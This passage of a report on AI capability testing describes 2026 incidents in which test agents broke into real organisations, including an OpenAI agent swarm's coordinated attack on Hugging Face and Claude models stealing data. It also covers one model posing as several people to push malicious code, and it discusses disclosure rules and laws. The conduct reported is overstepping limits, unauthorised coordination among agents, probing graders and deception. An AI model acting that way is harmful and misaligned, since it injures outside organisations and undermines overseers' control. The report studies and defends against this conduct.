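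The founding of Mechanize is better evidence that experience in measuring AI is useful for training it than that Epoch AI's tests became training material. The founders knew where models were failing and how to design tasks to expose those failures, and they could take that knowledge with them even if every test question stayed private. The founding does not prove that the tests themselves were reused. The announcement does not mention FrontierMath or any other Epoch AI benchmark, and the founders could have written new tasks without using the old ones.

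## When a capability test itself does harm

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a test of a dangerous ability could cause harm while it was running. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AISI also found agents trying to plant malicious code in a public software project.

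### Why these tests are riskier than ordinary use

Developers usually release a model with classifiers, separate programs that block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Testers switch these off to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. They also give the model tools, a lot of computing time and a goal that would be criminal outside a test. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the model must break into a computer and retrieve secret data.

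Switching off the classifiers leaves the model's own safety training in place. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the Claude models in the three incidents still had that training, although the company sometimes tests versions without it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that cyber tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. At that scale, even a very rare action is likely to happen at least once. In its July review, Anthropic found that a model had attacked a real organisation in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, 10,000 runs would have a 35% chance of producing at least one attack. In practice, the risk varied greatly with the model, the task and whether the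 model could reach the internet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a difficult test that requires a model to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

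According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. One agent also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said its products and customer data were unaffected.

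Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and announced this the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, though its chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

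Some of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where other developers could have trained on it.

Impossible tasks contributed heavily to the attack. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before July. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents that drove the attack had also used an extremely large amount of reasoning. AISI had found that larger computing budgets let models complete attacks they would otherwise fail, so testers have good reason to raise the budget. But at OpenAI, agents with more time to reason also tried riskier methods.

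The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had obtained it. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI emphasised their search for solutions online more. METR's account of the agents' reasons is provisional because its investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts.

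The agents in this case found previously unknown flaws in real systems and combined them, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, which would not have elicited this ability. But the case does not show how a released product would behave. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

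### Three developers and one outside tester

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had supplied the tests. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake let them reach the real internet. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

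| Model | Runs | Known consequences | When there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at one company | Identified the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
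| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this run in depth |

Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

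The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes similar disclosures by Meta and Google. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular. Google confirmed on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Those hacks also happened during tests by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

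Anthropic, Meta and Google all used the same outside tester, so their disclosures are weak evidence of how common such accidents are across the industry. The damage in these cases mainly shows that the tests were poorly isolated, and the disclosures reveal little about the limits of the models' abilities. The Claude models in the July disclosure used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which a properly closed test could have measured without involving a real company.

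In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, but it has since changed its mind about how much the faulty set-up explains. For the September assessment, researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence available to them. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the evidence suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Although the open connection made the harm possible, a better-behaved model would have stopped sooner.

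### The British tests with the internet open

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. The institute had deliberately given them internet access to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, so faulty isolation cannot explain these actions.

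Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. However, the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. The 21% therefore probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself.

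In the most serious attempt, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source software project and posed as several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

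The test's design contributed. In some runs, an error in the prompt made it look as if the task had no legitimate solution, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

Later experiments tried to separate the model's behaviour from the circumstances of the original test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports that in simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other developers. Anthropic also replayed the original run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models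 (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

These experiments study a model's tendencies, while AISI had set out to measure capabilities. A capability test becomes dangerous to outsiders when the model has a strong tendency to overstep, its filters are off, and it has internet access.

### How testing has changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It restarted internal tests once new protections were in place, and by 31 August it had also resumed external tests of unreleased models. Anthropic now asks outside testers to commit to several practices:

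- Tests run without internet access by default, and Anthropic and the tester discuss any exception beforehand.
- Testers check that each task has a solution.
- Every prompt says which targets and actions are allowed. It should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say that no internet is available.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

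AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert and said staff would have to justify any future internet access. In October, Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reported that the institute had decided to run future evaluations without internet access. AISI (2026) says it has also worked extensively on the security, isolation and monitoring of its tests.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning in any evaluation where the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and either asking for clarification or stopping safely.

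These changes could make tests less informative. AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so a test without it may miss some of what a model could do for them. A model that has learned to stop when a task looks impossible may also give up on one that is only very hard. The tester would then record a lower score than an attacker could get by retraining the model to persist. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by building finer network controls into its simulated networks.

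### Whether the tests brought the harm forward

The attacks came from models in a form that ordinary customers could not use. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. On this evidence, the tests brought harm forward, since the same organisations would probably not have suffered these attacks in July without them. According to the Associated Press, some critics blame many of the incidents on the companies' poor security.

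The other reading is that the tests exposed a danger that was coming anyway. A developer's filters protect people only while the developer controls the model, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Anyone running such a model could leave the filters off and choose real targets on purpose. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which also makes its mistakes look more useful. But one of the outside investigators took much the same view in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, and added that the incident might be the last such warning.

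Harmful behaviour also appeared outside tests of dangerous abilities. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the message as spam. OpenAI's agents had started exchanging unauthorised messages in May, during training. Deployment might therefore have revealed some of this behaviour later, though probably in milder forms while the usual safeguards were on.

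Even if the warning was valuable, testers might have been able to get it without harming anyone. Anthropic rebuilt a capture-the-flag task in simulation, where no outside company was at risk. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic designed this test only after learning from the real incidents what to look for. None of its earlier checks had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

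Results from a simulation are also harder to interpret. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification when its targets were real people.

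The tests harmed outsiders earlier than ordinary use would have, but the incidents also slowed the development of more capable models for a time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. It said the safety work had significantly delayed its frontier research. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

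## Rules proposed for what to share, with whom and when

Developers still largely decide what to disclose and when. Researchers have proposed rules that would leave them less choice, and legislators in the EU, California and New York have adopted some. Most of these rules would let a developer share a test score more widely than the technique that produced it. The rules differ more on whether rival developers should see the score, and on how outsiders can check it if the evidence stays secret.

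### Test results

The most guarded way to publish the result of a private test is to announce only whether the model reached a threshold score set in advance. Suppose the threshold is 50% and four successive models score 15%, 30%, 45% and 60%. The public hears "no" three times and then "yes". Rivals learn little about the developer's lead, but a government that relied on the announcements would have had no warning before the fourth model. A model that scored 95% would get the same announcement as one that scored 51%.

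Shevlane and colleagues suggested this kind of reporting between developers before a launch. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as the minimum a company should tell the public, because some companies had published less. In its report on Llama 3.1, for example, Meta said only that it had not detected a meaningful increase in malicious users' abilities. Where a full report would be a security risk, Bowen and colleagues want companies to give their methods and results to government institutes, which would write public summaries. The public would then have to trust the institute's account instead of relying only on the developer's.

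*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing results more widely. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive safety test results and evidence of dangerous abilities, but only governments would receive details of a model's design and training. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any. The sharing is meant to let developers check their own models for a newly discovered danger and improve their safeguards.

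Under this plan, rivals could also learn of a new ability before the public does. Shevlane and colleagues feared that companies would rush at that point. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing company names from reports to other developers, but admit that readers could sometimes guess the company from its tests. They leave open how long before or after a launch a developer should report, and they worry that a duty to disclose results may discourage some companies from testing rigorously.

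*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes rules for what the British and American AI institutes should tell their counterparts in other countries. The rules depend on whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security, and whether the information contains company secrets. The institutes would share "No Brainers", low-risk information such as testing standards, by default. They would decide case by case on "Gray Area" information, and would keep "High Trust" information from the wider network of institutes, though they might give it to a close ally.

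A result from before a launch is High Trust until the launch and falls into the Gray Area afterwards. The delay protects the companies' commercial secrets, which helps keep them willing to work with the institutes. It also reduces the time in which a leak could help a competitor. The risk of a leak rises with the number of recipients. If each institute independently had a 2% chance of leaking a result, the risk of at least one leak would be about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten.

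Tying disclosure to a model's launch date is an easy rule to follow, but some models, such as Anthropic's "Model 2", may never launch. The results for such a model could then stay secret for as long as the company uses it internally.

Even a published score can mislead readers who do not know how the testers obtained it. In its report on o3, OpenAI said that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in a format where the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later had both models identify every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have hidden a real improvement.

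McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard to prevent this kind of misunderstanding in chemistry and biology. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test concerns, how the test was built and graded, how the model's abilities were elicited, the scores, the comparison with human performance or another baseline, and the developer's conclusions. A report earns a point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

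Under STREAM, a developer can still get credit for a detail that is too dangerous to publish if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a poor test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully.

### Forecasts

Thurnherr places capability forecasts in the Gray Area. They could help governments agree on the risks and prepare for them, but a forecast that a model will be useful for a particular crime may give someone a reason to steal the model. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers describe current and planned training runs to governments, which could then make their own forecasts. STREAM asks developers to publish predictions about how models will perform in the near future.

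These proposals don't address the main complaint about METR's time-horizon graph, which is that a rising trend attracts investment. Thurnherr is cautious because a malicious actor might read the forecast. But an investor could respond to the same forecast without misusing any model, and vetting readers would not help once the prediction was public.

Waiting until launch to publish a forecast also defeats much of its purpose. Suppose a company predicts in January that its next model will gain an ability in October, and publishes the prediction when it launches the model in November. Readers can see whether the company forecasts well, but they have lost ten months they could have used to prepare.

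Secret forecasts are hard to check because a company can publish only the ones that proved correct. The private, time-stamped repositories that Wasil and colleagues proposed for research findings could solve this. A company would deposit every forecast with an outside party, which would later release all of them. Others could then judge how much to trust the company's next forecast, though the release would come too late to warn anyone about what the earlier ones predicted.

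### Test tasks

Governments can share the software that runs a test without sharing the test. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers general testing software such as AISI's Inspect unlikely to expose sensitive information. Members of an international network of AI institutes have already used it in a joint exercise. Thurnherr also places such software among the No Brainers, but places detailed testing methods, including tasks, in the Gray Area.

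Bucknall and colleagues point out that a numerical test of a dangerous ability lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress, which is a reason to keep the tasks themselves from a rival. They suggest that rival states work together on less sensitive subjects, such as testing whether models produce false or biased content. Joint research on how to verify claims about AI systems, and on shared safety procedures, seems safer to them than joint testing.

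McCaslin and colleagues want the public to see at least one example task and answer from each test, with the dangerous parts blacked out. Their invented example omits the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but readers can see that the question requires a long protocol and is of about average difficulty. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included no example from its private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the set tested memory for facts or the ability to plan.

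One example is much less useful than the whole set for finding mistakes. A reader who had seen only one FrontierMath problem could easily have missed all the errors that Epoch AI later corrected. Somebody outside the company therefore needs to see the whole set, even if the public does not.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, suggests developing systems for double-blind testing. The tester would have no direct access to the model's parameters, and the developer would not learn exactly which tests the tester ran. This would protect the model from theft and keep the tasks from being used in training. The document says such systems are known to be possible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires and do the engineering.

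### Elicitation techniques

Song and colleagues distinguish between warning others about a dangerous ability and explaining how to elicit it. If a company or country discovers that a system could help criminals around the world, it has an interest in telling others, including competitors, so that they can reduce the risk. But methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share". Bucknall and colleagues worry that a rival could use such a technique to improve its own system. Their example is the instruction to think step by step, which began as a prompt and later became part of how some reasoning models work.

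Rival states have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. An elicitation technique can't be separated from dangerous knowledge in this way, because the part that helps a tester find a dangerous ability also helps someone else use it.

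Kolt and colleagues propose a different division. In their biology examples, other developers and independent experts would receive details of the scaffolds and fine-tuning used in tests of dangerous abilities, while only governments would learn how a developer had optimised a model for particular biological tasks. But a developer might use the same fine-tuning method to test a model and to optimise it, and Kolt and colleagues accept that their categories overlap.

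Secrecy about elicitation makes a reassuring result especially hard to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers did too little to elicit it. STREAM gives partial credit for a list of methods, including a brief description of the prompts, tools and scaffold. Full credit requires much more, including the fine-tuning data and the limits on computing power.

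A company could also describe its effort without revealing its techniques. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a company reports that a team spent 240 hours over six weeks developing ways around a model's safeguards, and gives the number of methods without explaining any. Readers can judge from this whether the team tried seriously, but not whether it tried the right things. Stating the computing budget also helps, because a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one.

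### Models without their safeguards

Some tests require a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results for versions with and without safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be dangerous if someone steals it or gets around the refusals. Weak safeguards may be harmless for now if the model knows too little to be dangerous, but they will matter when the developer builds a more capable model.

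They illustrated this with chemistry questions from WMDP, the test that uses safer questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions to estimate what four released models knew, and 39 more openly dangerous versions to see whether the models would answer:

| Model | Estimated knowledge | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
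| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The knowledge scores alone would have made o1 and GPT-4o look about equally dangerous, and the refusals alone would have put o1 in the same group as Claude and Gemini, although an attacker who got past o1's safeguards would have gained more. These comparisons are illustrations and don't establish how safe the models are, because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and 39 requests are too few for precise estimates.

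Developers often train a model to refuse requests alongside its other behaviour, so they may have to make a separate version without refusal training for the test. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a security risk and recommend strict limits on access, but they would still require companies to let government agencies test such versions. They note that Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets authorities evaluate a model directly and examine its source code if necessary.

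Thurnherr classes access to unreleased models as High Trust, so the British and American institutes would not normally share it. Under these proposals, a few government bodies would do most of the outside checking of the most dangerous versions, and other countries and independent researchers would have to rely on those bodies' conclusions.

### Access for vetted researchers

One biology project took a middle course between publication and secrecy. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch dangerous requests. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software missed some of them. The team first warned the software's makers privately and helped them improve it, then published about two years after the project began.

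Anyone can read the article, but the team sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were. A researcher who wants restricted material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent organisation. Its experts check who the applicant is and what the material is for. If they approve, the applicant signs an agreement on its use and receives the material. The organisation can make a tier public if it stops being hazardous, and another body can take over if the organisation closes.

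Testers could deposit tasks, transcripts and scaffolds with a similar body. Outside researchers could then look for mistakes that wouldn't be visible in a published summary, and neither the developer nor the original tester would decide who saw the evidence. But vetting researchers takes time and expert staff, an approved researcher can still leak material, and the body may refuse capable people who don't have a well-known employer.

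The toxin study also had an advantage that many AI tests lack, because only a few organisations made the screening software and they could improve it before publication. If a model can find flaws in thousands of programs, no short list of companies can fix the problem. There seems to be no published measurement of how well the vetting has kept out dangerous applicants or admitted legitimate ones.

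### Coordinated disclosure to government

In computer security, someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a similar process in the United States for AI abilities that could do serious harm.

The process starts with a finder, who could be a developer, a hired tester, an independent researcher or a government evaluator. The finder reports the ability to a coordinator, preferably a government office, which judges how serious it is. The coordinator passes important reports to defenders who can respond to the danger, such as the agency responsible for protecting infrastructure, other AI companies or firms that make DNA. The defenders check the finding and prepare before the public learns of it.

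The proposal drew on interviews with 66 experts, many of whom thought existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. If companies do not know what counts, they may report too little, or so much that the coordinator cannot pick out the serious cases.

In computer security, people who find a flaw often give the maker a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publish whether or not the maker has fixed it. A coordinator for AI would need a comparable rule, because otherwise a government could keep an embarrassing finding secret indefinitely. But a fixed deadline suits an AI ability less well than a single flaw, since defenders may need years to secure everything the model can attack.

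Congress has not created the coordinator the proposal recommends. The proposal built on an executive order by President Biden that required developers to report safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with these duties. A company that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a detailed, normally unredacted report on a new model by the time it puts the model on the market. The company also publishes a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk, but can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August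 2026 to fine these developers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. When a large developer launches a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside testers. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

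The company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. No independent party has to confirm that a redaction was justified. STREAM is stricter because it gives a company credit for a hidden detail only if an outsider has seen it.

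New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 made its requirements similar to California's. It also allows redactions, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state requires developers to publish a full account of their elicitation techniques, so a company can obey both laws and still leave outsiders unable to judge how hard it tried to make its model succeed.

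### One discovery under two sets of rules

Suppose a Californian company tests a half-trained model in March. Without human help, the model takes control of a common type of hospital server in 12 of 40 attempts, using flaws that nobody had reported. The testers needed a scaffold that took two months to build. They forecast that the finished model will succeed in about 30 of 40 attempts. The company starts using the model internally in April and launches it in September.

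| Time | Coordinated disclosure | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| March | The company reports the result and the forecast to the coordinator, who alerts the agency responsible for cybersecurity. The agency repeats the test. | The company does not have to report the result immediately, because a successful test is not in itself a safety incident. |
| April to August | The agency and the company use the model to look for more flaws, and the server's makers repair them privately. | If the company assesses the catastrophic risk from internal use, it sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services. |
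| September | The company can publish the result after defenders have had about six months to prepare. | The company publishes a summary of its risk assessment and can redact sensitive details. |

Coordinated disclosure gives the hospitals much more time. A responsible company would probably tell the server's makers about the individual flaws under either set of rules, but without coordinated disclosure the makers might not learn that a model could soon find many more. The extra warning also makes a leak more likely, because more people know about the ability in March.

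The agency would also need the scaffold. If it tested the model with a simpler one and succeeded in only 1 of 40 attempts, it might dismiss the report as exaggerated. The company would therefore have to share its most sensitive technique with the government, but could keep it from rivals and the public.

In this version of coordinated disclosure, competitors learn about the ability no sooner than they would under California's law. If the company also joined the scheme Kolt and colleagues propose, competitors might hear about it before September. They could then check their own models for the same danger, or take the news as a reason to build better hacking agents. If the company sold the model in Europe and had signed the Code of Practice, the AI Office would receive a fuller report in September than the Californian public would.

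### Evidence on how well the rules work

STREAM is voluntary. Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against it. At least one report fully met 8 of the 23 criteria in their comparison. For another 8, at least one report partly met the criterion but none fully met it. No report met the remaining 7, which included giving example questions, describing elicitation in full and specifying what evidence would show that the company's conclusions were wrong.

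The quality varied even within a report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

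These companies were among the most open at the time, so the rest of the industry probably did worse. For most tests, two analysts graded the reports independently, and the companies could object to the grades. But all three researchers had helped write STREAM. The reports also came out before the standard did, so the comparison shows what companies were leaving out but not whether STREAM has changed their behaviour.

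Less is known about the other rules. Thurnherr's categories are provisional, and Thurnherr marks many of the risks and benefits in them as unclear. The case for coordinated disclosure rests on interviews and invented scenarios. California's law has applied only since January 2026. Grading later reports against STREAM would show whether companies had become more open. Finding out whether the rules limit acceleration or proliferation would also require tracing what rivals and attackers did with the information.
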